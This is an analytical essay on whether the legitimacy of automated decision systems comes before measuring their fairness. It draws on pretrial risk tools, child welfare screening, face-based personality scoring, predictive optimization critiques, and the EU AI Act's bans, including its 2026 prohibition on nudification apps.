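Barocas and colleagues define the question of legitimacy more broadly, as whether it is morally justifiable to use automated methods at all in a given situation. In their view, an institution making important decisions must show that its system is accurate, that the outcome it predicts serves goals everyone affected can accept, and that people can challenge the results. Stone and Mittelstadt object that these requirements concern how and for what purpose an institution uses its power. They fear that a company could meet all of them and wrongly conclude that it was entitled to decide.

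The argument has a different problem under each definition of legitimacy. If legitimacy includes accuracy, testing for it requires comparing groups, because a tool's overall accuracy could hide the fact that it predicts well for White defendants and little better than chance for Black defendants. An institution that decided whether a use was legitimate before making this comparison would lack some of the most important evidence.

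If legitimacy means only that the right people hold the power, it is separate from fairness, but this definition leaves out the mulching programme's main fault, which is its purpose. The programme would be no better if an elected parliament had authorised it. Stone and Mittelstadt cite the satire as making a similar point to theirs, but a system can have a wrongful purpose even when the decision maker has proper authority. For the satire's objection to come before questions of fairness, the first question has to be whether the use is permissible, which covers both authority and purpose.

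### Why "first" need not mean "earlier"

Legitimacy can matter more than fairness even if it isn't settled first. The city, for example, needed to know how a scoring system's errors were distributed before deciding whether to adopt the system.

Stone and Mittelstadt concede part of this. If the grant of a power requires its holder to use it fairly, an unfair decision goes beyond the power and is illegitimate. For example, a law might allow police to search people on reasonable suspicion. If they search one racial group far more often on weaker grounds, the pattern is evidence that they are doing something the law never authorised.

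They also concede that, although the apartheid government of South Africa had no right to rule, the state could permissibly enforce its laws against murder because preventing murder was so important. This weakens their argument further. Whether the police investigated the murders of Black people as seriously as those of White people would have mattered a great deal to people living under that government, even though equal treatment could not have made it legitimate.

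People can reject some uses without measuring anything. Nobody needs the satire's audit to reject mulching, and doing the audit would waste effort at best. But the more a verdict depends on how much good or harm a system does, and to whom, the less sense it makes to wait for the verdict before collecting those figures.

### Whether work on bias diverts attention

The argument's boldest claim is that measuring fairness helps keep bad systems in use. In an influential 2018 essay, *The Seductive Diversion of 'Solving' Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, Julia Powles and Helen Nissenbaum argued that work on bias distracts from whether a system should exist and lends approval to systems that survive the scrutiny. LPE Project quotes some of the questions they wanted people to ask instead, including "Which systems really deserve to be built?" and "who decides?"

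Barocas and colleagues, who cite the essay, add that advocates who reject a system often attack its disparities because that argument is easier to make. If the company then removes the disparities, it still hasn't answered the original objection, but the public has heard for months that the problem was bias.

This causal account is plausible, but neither *When is automated decision making legitimate?* nor Stone and Mittelstadt offer data to support it. The available evidence is mostly individual stories, some of which support the account while others count against it. In Real Life's *Odd Numbers*, Pasquale admits that he concentrated too much on narrow legal questions. He gave a talk in 2016 that focused on reforming how Uber rated and deactivated its drivers, and later thought he had played down larger questions about economic power.

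Campaigns over pretrial risk assessment suggest the opposite effect. These tools estimate whether defendants will miss a court date or commit a crime if a judge releases them before trial. According to Law360's *Pretrial Risk Assessment Is Biased And Indefensible*, an opinion article, interest groups first asked for transparency about the tools and later, as evidence against the tools mounted, demanded an end to their use. The Pretrial Justice Institute, which had long focused on racial bias, publicly condemned its own earlier support for them. Here, studying how the tools worked seems to have led people to ask whether courts should use them. But the article argues against the tools, and this history cannot show what the groups would have done without the research on bias.

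Researchers could get better evidence by comparing similar counties that adopted the same tool at about the same time, some with published bias audits and some without, and recording how long each kept it. If the counties with audits kept the tool longer, the fear of misplaced approval would have some support. But counties that commission audits probably differ in other ways, such as having more active campaigners, and those differences could also affect how long they keep the tool.

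Pasquale describes a first wave of research that tries to improve existing systems and a second that asks whether anyone should use them and who should govern them. He considers the two "largely complementary" for now, because the first has made the public aware of the systems' biases and limits, and the second has slowed adoption enough to leave time for reforms. He expects conflict where an improvement also extends a system's reach, as when developers add more minority faces to a face recognition database.

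### Relief while the dispute continues

The harm-reduction reply to the argument that legitimacy comes first is that people who want to abolish a system can still have obligations to those it will harm in the meantime. A defendant facing a judge tomorrow cannot wait for the country to agree on whether courts should use risk scores. If the score is likely to be wrong, correcting it may keep that person out of jail.

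Robinson and Koepke (2021) report that many civil rights advocates want pretrial risk tools to play no role at all, and also want strict limits on them wherever courts keep using them. These demands are consistent, just as someone can oppose prisons and still campaign for prisoners to have doctors. But winning those limits might make courts less likely to abandon the tools.

Suppose a tool causes the wrongful detention of 1,000 people a year, and a campaign will get it abolished in five years. A repair available now would reduce the number to 800 a year, preventing 1,000 wrongful detentions over the five years. But if the repair also delays abolition by making the public less interested in it, each year of delay adds 800 wrongful detentions. The repair does more good than harm unless it delays abolition by more than 15 months. If it cut the number to 500 a year, it would do more good than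 harm with any delay of less than five years.

The calculation shows why the lack of evidence about diversion matters so much. Two people who both want abolition and agree about everything else may disagree about the repair because one expects a delay of six months and the other expects three years. Consent matters as well as the number of detentions, because the people asked to stay in jail for the sake of a future victory may never have agreed to bear that burden.

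The reply supports only repairs that reduce harm. A repair that moved 200 wrongful detentions a year from Black defendants to White defendants might make the system fairer, but the same number of people would be wrongly jailed. In the satire, the repair killed more people and saved none, so a defender of the audit could not appeal to harm reduction.

### Systems that officials stopped

Complaints about unequal treatment have led governments to stop using some systems altogether. The British Home Office used software called the streaming tool to sort visa applications. The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants challenged it in court as discriminatory under the Equality Act 2010 and as irrational, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review* (2020). The government stopped using the tool before the hearing.

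The case concerned legitimacy in a legal sense as well as discrimination, because the court would have decided whether the government was allowed to use the tool. Monckton Chambers' *Nikolaus Grubeck and Ciar McAndrew act for JCWI in successful challenge* (2020), written by the claimants' lawyers, describes the decision as a suspension "pending a redesign of the process". The victory was limited because the Home Office agreed to consider its use of nationality and to assess any new system's effect on equality, but not to stop sorting applicants automatically.

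In June 2022, Oregon's child protection agency stopped using an algorithm that scored families to help hotline staff decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Ho and Burke (2022), in *Oregon dropping AI tool used to help decide child abuse cases*, report that the agency said it did so to reduce disparities. The decision came weeks after the Associated Press published findings about the tool that had inspired Oregon's, which was used in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. In its first years, that tool flagged a disproportionate number of Black children for "mandatory" investigation, according to WHYY's *An algorithm that screens for child neglect raises concerns*.

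There is some evidence that disparity analysis succeeded in Oregon after arguments from principle had failed. Senator Ron Wyden, who had long been concerned about the state's algorithms, contacted the agency again to ask about racial bias after the Pennsylvania story appeared. But a spokesman said officials had been considering a change for a long time, and he declined to explain the decision fully. Oregon replaced the algorithm with another screening system, so the agency had not accepted an objection to screening families in general.

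Later evidence about the Pennsylvania tool shows the risk of relying on disparities alone. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) examined reports of neglect made to Allegheny County between 2010 and 2020. Before the county introduced the tool in August 2016, its staff were 11 percentage points more likely to investigate a report if it involved a Black child. The tool narrowed this gap by 3.3 points. It also narrowed the racial gap in removals of children from their homes within three months by about 1.7 points, or 48%.

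To check the second result, the researchers used abuse reports as a comparison group. Pennsylvania law requires the county to investigate all such reports, so the tool could not influence whether the county investigated them. The researchers found a similar effect. The rates at which the county wrongly investigated families and wrongly left reports uninvestigated also fell for both Black and White children.

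These findings are compatible with the earlier ones, because the tool's own flags could fall disproportionately on Black families while decisions made by staff without the tool were even more unequal. One weakness of the study is that Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan also co-wrote the paper on the tool's development. Another is that the researchers judged errors by whether the county later removed the child. Like the cost of hospital care, removal reflects what an institution did, which may not match what a child needed.

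If the results hold, anyone who opposed the Allegheny tool only because of its racial disparities now has a reason to support it. That reason does not apply to people who think the state should not score parents using records of their past troubles. Campaigners who hold this view may have gained an ally by arguing about disparities in 2022, but the same argument now favours their opponents.

### Who may declare a use illegitimate

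Under the rule that legitimacy comes first, somebody must decide whether a use is legitimate. The people it affects seem the obvious choice, but they and their representatives often disagree.

In May 2017 five organisations, including several that represent public defenders, endorsed pretrial risk tools that researchers had validated, according to a note in *Joint Statement Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* (2019). Public defenders represent many of the people the tools score. The organisations were comparing the tools with money bail, which keeps defendants in jail if they cannot pay for their release. The National Association for Public Defense's *Joint Statement in Support of the Use of Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* argued that the tools had increased releases, including for people of colour. It said that concerns about racial bias should guide how courts use the tools but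 should not deter courts from using them.

In July 2018 more than 100 groups took a different position, urging courts to reconsider replacing money bail with the tools. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *More than 100 Civil Rights, Digital Justice, and Community-Based Organizations Raise Concerns* presents them as speaking for millions of people affected by mass incarceration. Route Fifty's *Pretrial Risk Assessments Come Under Fire From Civil Rights Groups* (2018) noted that some other organisations trying to end money bail disagreed. Both sides could reasonably claim to represent defendants, and both wanted fewer of them in jail. In their more guarded 2019 statement, the defenders still wanted concerns about bias to guide the use of the tools, but they dropped the clause saying that those concerns should not deter it.

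Individual consent would avoid the need for representatives. Stone and Mittelstadt point out that valid consent requires people to understand what they are agreeing to and to have a reasonable alternative. A defendant, for example, cannot choose a court that doesn't use risk scores. Poor people usually have the fewest alternatives, so a system could be legitimate for its richer users but not its poorer ones.

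Public opinion cannot settle the matter either. Volkswagen, Wells Fargo and Enron all had good reputations until their misconduct came to light. Stone and Mittelstadt add that people become reluctant to question an institution once it is part of their daily lives, and that automated systems can seem more objective than they are.

Stone and Mittelstadt are most hopeful about democratic authorisation, in which legislatures and regulators would decide who may use automated systems and within what limits, and leave the technical details to experts. Governments already regulate insurance this way, by setting rules on capital and discrimination without fixing each customer's premium. Citizens never have completely equal influence over such decisions, so Stone and Mittelstadt treat legitimacy as a matter of degree.

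This proposal makes disparity analysis more useful than the rest of their argument suggests. They want voters to have the information needed to judge policies, which surely includes how a system treats different groups. Comparisons are especially important when most voters will never be subject to the system. A majority may readily approve a tool whose mistakes fall on a minority, and that approval is weak evidence that the burden is acceptable.

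Voters can also authorise something terrible, such as mulching. Judging a use illegitimate is different from prohibiting it. Anyone may argue that a use is wrong, even when a majority supports it, and the strength of the argument depends on its reasons. Stopping other people from using a system takes authority, which courts and legislatures have and researchers mostly lack, though researchers can still refuse to help.

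People may never agree on whether a use of AI is legitimate, so a strict rule against measuring its fairness until they do could benefit the institutions the rule is meant to restrain. A police force that did not want an audit could reply that the system's legitimacy was still being debated, and keep using it in the meantime.

### Which claim of irrelevance survives

None of the objections above undermines the claim that disparity analysis cannot show a use to be permissible. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) makes this claim when it calls fairness a necessary condition for just AI "but not a sufficient one". The mulching programme remains a clear counterexample to the view that equal results are enough.

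The legitimacy of a use takes priority over its fairness. If nobody may use a system for some purpose, making the system fairer does not change that. But a use does not always have to be justified before its fairness is measured, because the measurements often help show whether the use is permissible, and people under an illegitimate system still have an interest in fair treatment.

Measuring fairness sometimes does harm. Fixing a disparity can extend a harmful system to more people, as in the satire, and a company can use a good audit to avoid the question of whether its system should be used at all. Nobody has shown that measurement usually has these effects. Anyone Logan-Nolan asks to audit its software should refuse. But someone who thinks courts should not use pretrial risk tools may have good reason to accept a request to audit one, provided they can publish their objection with the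 results.

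## What makes a use unacceptable whatever its disparities

People who agree to audit a tool they oppose need to know which of their objections a good result would resolve. To find out, Narayanan suggests asking whether it would be just for courts to use COMPAS if ProPublica had found no racial gap in its errors. Anyone who answers no has an objection that equal results cannot resolve.

### Two tests for an objection

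Two tests apply to an objection to any AI system. The *equality test* is to imagine that the system has no disparities and ask whether the objection still stands. The *accuracy test* is to imagine that it makes no errors and ask the same question.

The tests can give different results, because a system that makes no errors can still produce disparities. In the earlier loan example, a model that predicted every default correctly would refuse 50% of the first group and 20% of the second. That would satisfy someone whose objection is that the model refuses loans to people who would repay, but not someone who objects to unequal refusal rates, perhaps because past discrimination left one group poorer.

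The equality test also reveals complaints that only sound comparative. For example, if developers equalize cancer software by making it worse for other patients, a Black patient whose cancer went undetected is no better off, so that patient's complaint was about more than the gap.

The accuracy test should use a hypothetical system that is right about what it is meant to measure, such as medical need, and not only about a proxy, such as cost.

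| Use | Objection that equal results answer | Objection that perfect accuracy answers | Objection that neither answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending on predicted default | One group gets fewer loans | Reliable payers are refused | The lender reads applicants' private messages |
| Scoring personality from video | Women score lower than men | A bookshelf raises the score | Applicants must perform for a machine |
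| Detention on predicted crime | Black defendants are wrongly flagged more often | Harmless people go to jail | The state jails people for things they have not done |
| Fake nude images | Most of the people depicted are women | The pictures look wrong | The person never agreed |

In lending, the objection in the last column is to reading private messages. A lender can stop doing that and still predict defaults, so most of the dispute is about errors and disparities.

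Narayanan thinks the main harm of video interviews is that they demean applicants, who have to work out what will get a high score from a machine. This harm would remain even if every group passed at the same rate. It would probably be smaller if the scores were accurate, since people put up with demanding exams when they can see how the exams relate to the job. But some applicants would still resent being judged by software, however good it was.

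Fake nude images are unusual because removing the errors makes things worse. A more convincing picture does more harm to the person in it.

The tests sort objections but don't show how serious they are. An objection can pass both tests and still be minor, and one that fails a test can be decisive in practice because real systems make errors.

### Detention on predicted crime

Detention is the hardest of the four uses to judge. Narayanan describes jailing people to prevent future offences as "precrime", and summarises two objections from legal scholars: that it undermines the state's commitment to treating people as responsible agents, and that it shifts the aim of justice from rehabilitating people to confining them. Perfect prediction would not resolve either objection, because the defendant still hasn't committed the predicted crime and might have been persuaded not to.

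A serious reply is that states quarantine people with dangerous infections without blaming them for anything, and that few people would want a court to release a defendant who was certain to kill a witness. Narayanan takes no side and says only that people should have this debate regardless of the racial figures.

A different objection is that detention does more harm than it prevents. If p is the probability that a defendant will commit a crime when released, detention prevents more harm than it causes only if:

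p × harm of the crime > harm of the detention

Suppose people consider a robbery twice as bad as a month in jail. Detaining someone for a month to prevent a robbery would then be justified only if the probability that they would otherwise commit one were above 50%. If people consider the two equally bad, detention would be justified only if the robbery were otherwise certain.

Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson, whose work Narayanan cites, asked survey respondents to choose between being the victim of various crimes and spending various lengths of time in jail. They concluded that even short periods in jail are so harmful that only an extremely high risk of serious crime could justify detention, and that no existing tool can identify people who pose such a risk. Hypothetical choices are an imperfect guide to what people would prefer. But if the result is roughly right, current detention practice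 is unjustified, and showing this requires no comparison between races.

This objection would not apply to a perfect tool, at least for the most serious crimes. Someone who relies on the objection should therefore be willing to reconsider if prediction improves enough, but better prediction gives no reason to reconsider to those who think it is wrong to jail people for future acts.

### Wrongful purposes and violated rights

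Objections to a use of AI that would hold even if there were no disparities between groups usually rest on one of four grounds: the purpose is wrong, the means violate a right, the tool does not work, or prediction is the wrong basis for the decision.

A use of AI can have a wrong purpose even when the technology is ordinary. Software that picks out lonely pensioners for a fraudster might use the same methods as software that picks them out for a visit from a charity. Mulching is the extreme case of a wrong purpose. People disagree least about this reason for calling a use unacceptable, but it rules out few systems, since most developers can name some respectable aim.

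A use of AI can have a good purpose and still rely on unacceptable means. Facebook has used software to predict which users are at risk of suicide, so that someone can check on them. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) uses this example to illustrate a threat to privacy and civil liberties. Better predictions would save more lives, but they would still depend on monitoring what people write to their friends.

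Nudification also violates a right. The picture is wrong because the person did not agree to it, and an adult may consent to the same picture. Such rights can have exceptions. For example, a doctor may need an image of an unconscious patient's body to treat an emergency, and few people would insist on waiting for consent.

### Tools that do not work

Narayanan cites Raji and colleagues (2022), who argue that many AI products may not work. Debates about using AI ethically often leave out the question of whether a product works. If it doesn't, it has no benefits to weigh against its harms.

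Epic, a US health technology company, released a tool in 2017 to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool's accuracy is usually stated as an AUC, which is the chance that it scores a random patient who develops sepsis higher than one who doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Wang and colleagues report that Epic claimed between 0.76 and 0.83, and that hundreds of hospitals adopted the tool before a 2021 study measured 0.63. Epic later stopped selling the one-size-fits-all version. A comparison between groups could have missed the problem if the tool performed equally badly for every group.

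A tool that fails can often be repaired, so the objection is stronger when there is reason to think that no version could work. Critics argue this about software that judges character from faces. *The Return of Pseudosciences in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) traces this practice, called physiognomy, to Babylonian omens. *Facing Identity* (2024) discusses a modern example by Wu and Zhang, who claimed that their software could tell from a photograph, with 89.51% accuracy, whether someone was a criminal.

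Even if that figure held outside the laboratory, it would be much less useful than it sounds. Suppose 1% of a crowd of 10,000 people are criminals, and the software correctly classifies 90% of the criminals and 90% of everyone else. It will flag 90 criminals and 990 other people, so about 11 of every 12 flags will be wrong.

A deeper problem is that records can show who has been convicted, but conviction depends on police, witnesses and juries as well as on conduct. If juries distrust certain faces, software could learn to predict convictions from faces without learning anything about who commits crimes. *Facing Identity* describes a critique by Agüera y Arcas, Mitchell and Todorov, who link such work to the racist history of physiognomy.

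### What a face can predict

Better evidence for face reading comes from Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Personality Extraction from Faces*. They used software to estimate five standard personality traits, including conscientiousness and extraversion, from photographs of about 96,000 people with American MBA degrees. Most of the photographs came from LinkedIn. Other researchers had trained the software on photographs of people who had filled in personality questionnaires.

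The scores predicted careers to some extent. Men whose scores put them in the top fifth for desirable traits earned 8.4% more in their first job after the degree than men in the bottom fifth, and the difference for women was 11.8%. After adjusting for race, attractiveness, age, business school and features of the photograph, the researchers found gaps of 4.3% for men and 4.7% for women. They note that the gap for men is larger than the 3.5% gap between White and Black men in the same data. Most of the variation in careers remained unexplained, and the pay figures were a data company's estimates.

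It does not follow that the software reads character. Its scores correlated with people's own questionnaire answers at between 0.14 and 0.36, so they accounted for roughly 2% to 13% of the variation in those answers. Guenzel and colleagues point out that this is not far below the correlations of 0.30 to 0.41 between people's answers and their coworkers' opinions of them. But they leave open why faces and personality would be related, mentioning genes, hormones and the way other people react to a face as possible explanations.

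The last explanation matters most for hiring. If employers favour people who look conscientious, a score for looking conscientious will predict pay even if it has nothing to do with how anyone works. An employer who adopted the score would be copying earlier employers' prejudice and calling it a measurement. *Knowing You at First Glance* (2026), which describes a more recent model, says that the model's scores reflect the impression a face makes and not the person's actual personality, and advises against using it for high-stakes decisions.

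Gizmodo called the MBA study "AI phrenology", after the discredited practice of judging character from the shape of the skull. That is a fair warning about how employers might use the method, but the claim that faces predict nothing about careers now looks too strong. Critics who rely on that claim could lose the argument if the predictions improve. They would do better to add an objection that holds even if the predictions are accurate, such as that people should not lose jobs because of the shape of their faces. Guenzel and colleagues raise a similar concern about individual autonomy.

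### Why a useless tool wrongs people

*When is automated decision making legitimate?* explains why a tool that doesn't work wrongs the applicants as well as wasting the employer's money. A coach who picks runners by the colour of their trainers applies the rule consistently, but the rule doesn't help the team win, so the runners who are left out have been treated differently for no reason. The textbook argues that when a decision concerns a job or a loan, respect for the people affected requires even a private company to have a better basis for it.

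Choosing at random is sometimes reasonable, however. Wang and colleagues, who include two of the textbook's three authors, suggest partial lotteries for scarce university places or research grants, in which everyone who meets a minimum standard would enter the draw. An open lottery still satisfies the demand for reasons, because nobody can tell which of the qualified candidates will do best. Unlike a useless personality test, it gives them all the same chance without labelling any of them unsuitable.

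### The case against predictive optimization

Wang and colleagues make the broadest argument that prediction can be the wrong basis for a decision. They criticize *predictive optimization*, which means using machine learning to predict something about a person's future and then using the prediction to make a decision about that person. A university does this if it admits the applicants with the highest predicted first-year grades, but not if it admits everyone above a fixed exam mark or uses software that imitates its admissions staff.

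The researchers read 387 articles, reports and web pages and found 47 possible examples. They then studied eight that seriously affect people's lives and are widely used. These were COMPAS, the Allegheny County child welfare tool, the hospital software that predicted costs, Facebook's suicide prediction, and products for hiring, lending, life insurance and identifying students who might drop out.

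They checked each of the eight against seven objections. The last two columns below apply the equality and accuracy tests to those objections.

| Objection | Example | Do equal results answer it? | Does perfect accuracy answer it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A good prediction may not lead to a good decision | A student who will drop out because of a move to another city gains little from extra help | No | No |
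| The prediction is about a proxy | Arrests stand in for crimes | No | Yes |
| The tool meets people unlike those in its data | Some courts used a tool where violent reoffending was less than a tenth as common as in its data | No | Yes |
| People's futures are hard to predict | A model with two facts about each defendant nearly matched COMPAS, which had 137 | No | Yes |
| The tool performs differently for different groups | COMPAS's false positive rates | Yes | Yes, for errors |
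| People cannot effectively challenge the result | Defendants cannot correct the data about them that COMPAS uses | No | Partly |
| People change their behaviour to suit the tool | Borrowers open store cards to raise their credit scores | No | Partly |

Most of these objections are about predictions that go wrong, so they belong with the complaint that a tool doesn't work. The strongest argument against prediction as such, in the first row, is that knowing what will happen to somebody is different from knowing what to do about it.

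Acting on a prediction can change the outcome. A lender that expects a borrower to struggle may charge more interest, and the higher payments make default more likely. A judge who sets higher bail because of a predicted risk may increase the chance of reoffending. The prediction can then come true partly because somebody acted on it, and it would still count as a success in a check of accuracy. Some economists have argued that prediction is often enough, as when deciding whether to carry an umbrella, which has no effect on the weather. Wang and colleagues found no case like the umbrella among the systems they examined.

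Prediction also limits the actions people consider. A score for the risk of missing a court date encourages a judge to detain people with high scores, but it doesn't show who would turn up if the court helped them get there.

The researchers also invent a state, West Dakota, that replaces its minimum driving age with a prediction of each applicant's risk of an accident. The state expects 15% fewer accidents among teenagers and 10% more teenage drivers. The predictions work less well than hoped, but some of the problems would remain even if they were perfect. Families could not plan, because nobody would know when a child would qualify. Teenagers who were refused would get no usable explanation. An age limit is a crude guide to risk, but everyone knows the rule in advance and can see that it has been applied correctly.

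### How far the argument reaches

Wang and colleagues found evidence for every objection in every case, and concluded that people should presume predictive optimization illegitimate until its developers show otherwise. Campaigners now usually have to prove that a system does harm, but under this proposal developers would have to answer 27 questions before anyone used it.

The evidence is less uniform than the conclusion. Of the 56 combinations of case and objection, 34 had only partial or circumstantial support, including all seven for the life insurance product. The researchers plausibly explain this by companies' secrecy and a shortage of studies, but these also mean that nobody knows how serious the faults are. The researchers drew the objections from past controversies and then tested them on prominent systems, so it isn't surprising that the objections fitted.

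The alternatives to algorithmic prediction have faults too. Judges also predict reoffending, usually without recording how. Narayanan quotes a simulation by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues in which an algorithm's predictions could have reduced jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime, and also reduced racial disparities. A simulation cannot show what judges would do with such a tool. But if the actual reduction in jailing were even half as large, rejecting these tools would leave many people in jail unnecessarily.

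Wang and colleagues accept that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative is worse. They also ask for less justification when little is at stake. A travel agency that predicts who wants a holiday and sends those people advertisements is using predictive optimization, but a bad guess harms hardly anyone. The demand for justification grows when the decision is severe, when it imposes a burden, and when people cannot go elsewhere. Pretrial detention meets all three conditions. Lending usually meets fewer, because a refused applicant can try another lender.

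In the version of the paper published in 2024, Wang and colleagues narrow their thesis to the claim that predictive optimization fails "on its own terms". That fits their evidence better. Evidence that systems are less accurate, fair and efficient than their sellers promise is a strong reason to distrust them, but it does not show that a system that performed as promised would be wrong to use.

### When the disparity is the purpose

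An ethnicity detector does not fit the division that the four grounds might suggest, between uses that are wrong because of their disparities and uses that are wrong for some other reason. Suppose a government connects street cameras to software that recognises members of an ethnic minority and alerts the police whenever one walks past.

Applying the equality test to this system would mean abolishing it. If the cameras raised alerts for every group at the same rate, they would no longer detect ethnicity. The government would then have a system for watching everybody, which people could oppose for other reasons. Correcting a smaller disparity, such as the cameras missing more women than men from the minority, would only spread the harm, as the repair did in the mulching satire.

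The accuracy test gives a similar result. If the system made no errors, it would no longer stop people from other groups by mistake, but it would identify every member of the minority.

Singling out a minority is a comparative wrong, and it is also the purpose of this system. Measuring the disparity cannot show how to fix the system, because the only remedy is to stop using it. Being followed by the police without grounds may also be a noncomparative wrong, since it would still be objectionable if it happened to everyone.

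The same software could have an acceptable use. Researchers checking whether a camera system works equally well for every ethnic group need some way to sort their test photographs by ethnicity. A ban on the capability would stop this use as well as the sorting of pedestrians for the police.

### How European law draws the line

The European Union's AI Act separates these questions. Article 5 bans certain uses outright, and the original bans have applied since February 2025. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes the Act as the first law in the world to draw such "red lines". The Act imposes requirements, rather than bans, on a longer list of "high-risk" uses.

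Lending and automated hiring are both on the high-risk list. Providers, the companies that develop such systems or sell them under their own name, must have procedures to detect, prevent and correct biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination or harm people's fundamental rights. The requirements will apply from 2 December 2027, more than a year later than first planned, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

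No bias test can make a banned use acceptable. Article 5, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, bans predicting that a person will commit a crime solely from a profile of that person or an assessment of their personality. This ban does not cover tools that support a human assessment already based on verifiable facts linked to a crime. Article 5 also bans one method of building face recognition databases, the indiscriminate collection of pictures from the internet or security cameras.

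Another ban covers software that infers sensitive characteristics, including race, from people's faces or bodies. It exempts labelling or filtering biometric data that was lawfully acquired, including in law enforcement. An auditor sorting photographs could use that exemption, but a police force might try to use it too.

The EU AI Act bans the use of AI to infer people's emotions only in workplaces and schools, with exceptions for medical or safety reasons. *Recital 44* gives two reasons for the ban. The science is doubtful, because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations. Employees and pupils are also in a weak position to refuse. EPIC, an American privacy group, goes further on the science and argues that outward signs may never reveal what someone feels, because people often hide their anger to avoid a conflict.

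If the technology became accurate, the imbalance of power would be the only remaining reason for the ban, but it would probably be enough. An employee might object even more to a manager who could always detect boredom than to one who had to guess.

### The 2026 amendment

Neither the original AI Act nor the European Commission's 2025 proposal to amend it banned nudification. Cuatrecasas reports that the Council, which represents national governments, and the European Parliament added the ban in March 2026. The final text, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), also bans AI systems that make child sexual abuse material. Both bans took effect on 2 December 2026.

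A provider can break the law in two ways. The first is to provide a system meant to produce the banned material. The second is to provide a system that was not built for this purpose but foreseeably and repeatedly produces such material without significant technical modification, and that lacks reasonable and adequate measures to prevent this.

The law has a different rule for deployers, the organisations and professionals who use a system. They break the law only if they use the system for the purpose of making the material.

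| System | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| An app for undressing people in photographs without their consent | Banned because of its purpose | Banned from using it this way |
| A general image generator that readily makes such pictures and has no effective safeguards | Banned because of the missing safeguards | May use it for lawful pictures |
| A general image generator with adequate safeguards, which a deployer deliberately evades | Allowed, but must respond to reported misuse | Banned from using it this way |
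| A virtual fitting room that exposes no intimate parts | Allowed | Allowed |

Private individuals acting for themselves are not deployers under the Act, so they are mainly a matter for the criminal law.

The rule based on purpose is close to a complete ban. An app meant to undress people without their consent would still be banned if its maker added filters. The rule based on safeguards is conditional, so adding filters can make an illegal general image generator legal. The regulation lists possible safeguards, including removing harmful images from training data, teaching a model to refuse, filtering its output and acting on reports of abuse.

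The ban on intimate images covers realistic pictures, video and audio of identifiable people who have not given explicit consent. It does not cover cartoons or changes that expose nothing further, such as a new background. The ban on child abuse material applies regardless of consent, though national law can allow some exceptions, for example so that testers can check whether a system's safeguards work.

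The regulation notes that intimate images harm women in particular. European Parliament's *AI Act* quotes Michael McNamara, one of the members who led the work on the law, saying that the apps affect "overwhelmingly women". The disparity helped make the case for a ban, but it isn't part of the offence, so an app that undressed only men would also be illegal.

### Objections to the line

Some critics think the exceptions are too wide. Caso (2025), in *In the name of security (against science)*, argues that the Act cites serious doubts about the science of emotion recognition but bans it only in narrow settings. The medical exception can be defended because a clinic is normally trying to help the person it examines. Leaving the police and border control out of the ban is harder to defend. Biometric Update's *Is the EU AI Act leaving a backdoor for emotion recognition?* reported concerns that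 this would leave room for projects like iBorderCtrl, an EU-funded lie detector for travellers. A border guard has more power over a traveller than most employers have over their staff, so the Act's own reasoning seems to apply more strongly at the border.

Other critics think the same ban is too wide. According to Business Reporter, Michel Valstar, who runs a company in the field, warned that it could stop hospitals from using the technology to train doctors to be more empathetic. Valstar has a commercial interest, but the example is reasonable, because such training would be a workplace use with little obvious danger and might not count as medical.

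Many of the terms are also vague. *Recital 18*, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, defines emotion recognition to include feelings such as excitement and contempt but not physical states such as pain and fatigue. Personality traits are not among its examples. Software that scores applicants for excitement therefore seems to be banned, while software that scores them for extraversion may be only high-risk, even if both analyse the same smiles. The ban on crime prediction applies to predictions based "solely" on a personality profile, so a developer might try to escape it by adding one fact about a past offence. Nobody yet knows which safeguards courts will accept as "reasonable and adequate" for an image generator. Freshfields, another law firm, notes that the Commission's guidelines call for a case-by-case assessment.

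Vagueness has some advantages. A precise list of forbidden techniques would soon be out of date, and developers could design around it. But vagueness also leads cautious companies to give up harmless products, and victims must wait for a court to decide what the words mean.

The most basic objection is that reasonable people disagree about what is unacceptable. It is hard to find anyone who defends nudification in principle, although the European Parliament's vote for the amendment (423 to 57, with 174 abstentions) is a poor measure of agreement because the package also postponed the high-risk rules. Detaining people for crimes they are predicted to commit has thoughtful defenders and opponents, who can agree about every figure in an audit and still disagree about whether the practice is acceptable.

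The two tests cannot resolve such a dispute, but they can clarify what it is about. If a defender of risk scores and an opponent both imagine a perfect tool and still disagree, more research on accuracy will not settle their disagreement. A legislature then has to choose between competing values. Instead of a ban, it could adopt the burden of proof that Wang and colleagues propose. That also has a drawback, because some defendants would stay in jail while the developer of a useful tool tried to prove its case.

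## Police face recognition and welfare fraud detection

Governments have already had to make such choices about police face recognition and software that looks for fraud in welfare applications. Critics say both tools treat some groups worse than others, and many of them think officials should not use the tools on anybody.

### Tests of face recognition

The best-known study of racial gaps in face software is *Gender Shades*, which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published in 2018. They collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and had software from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ label each person male or female. Each product mislabeled fewer than 1% of the lighter-skinned men and between 20.8% and 34.7% of the darker-skinned women.

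Labelling a face male or female is a different task from recognising whose face it is. *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reports that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) compared recognition error rates across groups for more than 100 commercial systems. When software in NIST's 2019 study had to decide whether two photographs showed the same person, false positives were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for White faces, depending on the algorithm (Mills, 2026, *Facial Recognition Moratorium Act Reintroduced*). The gaps persisted in NIST's September 2026 results (Singal, 2026, *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*).

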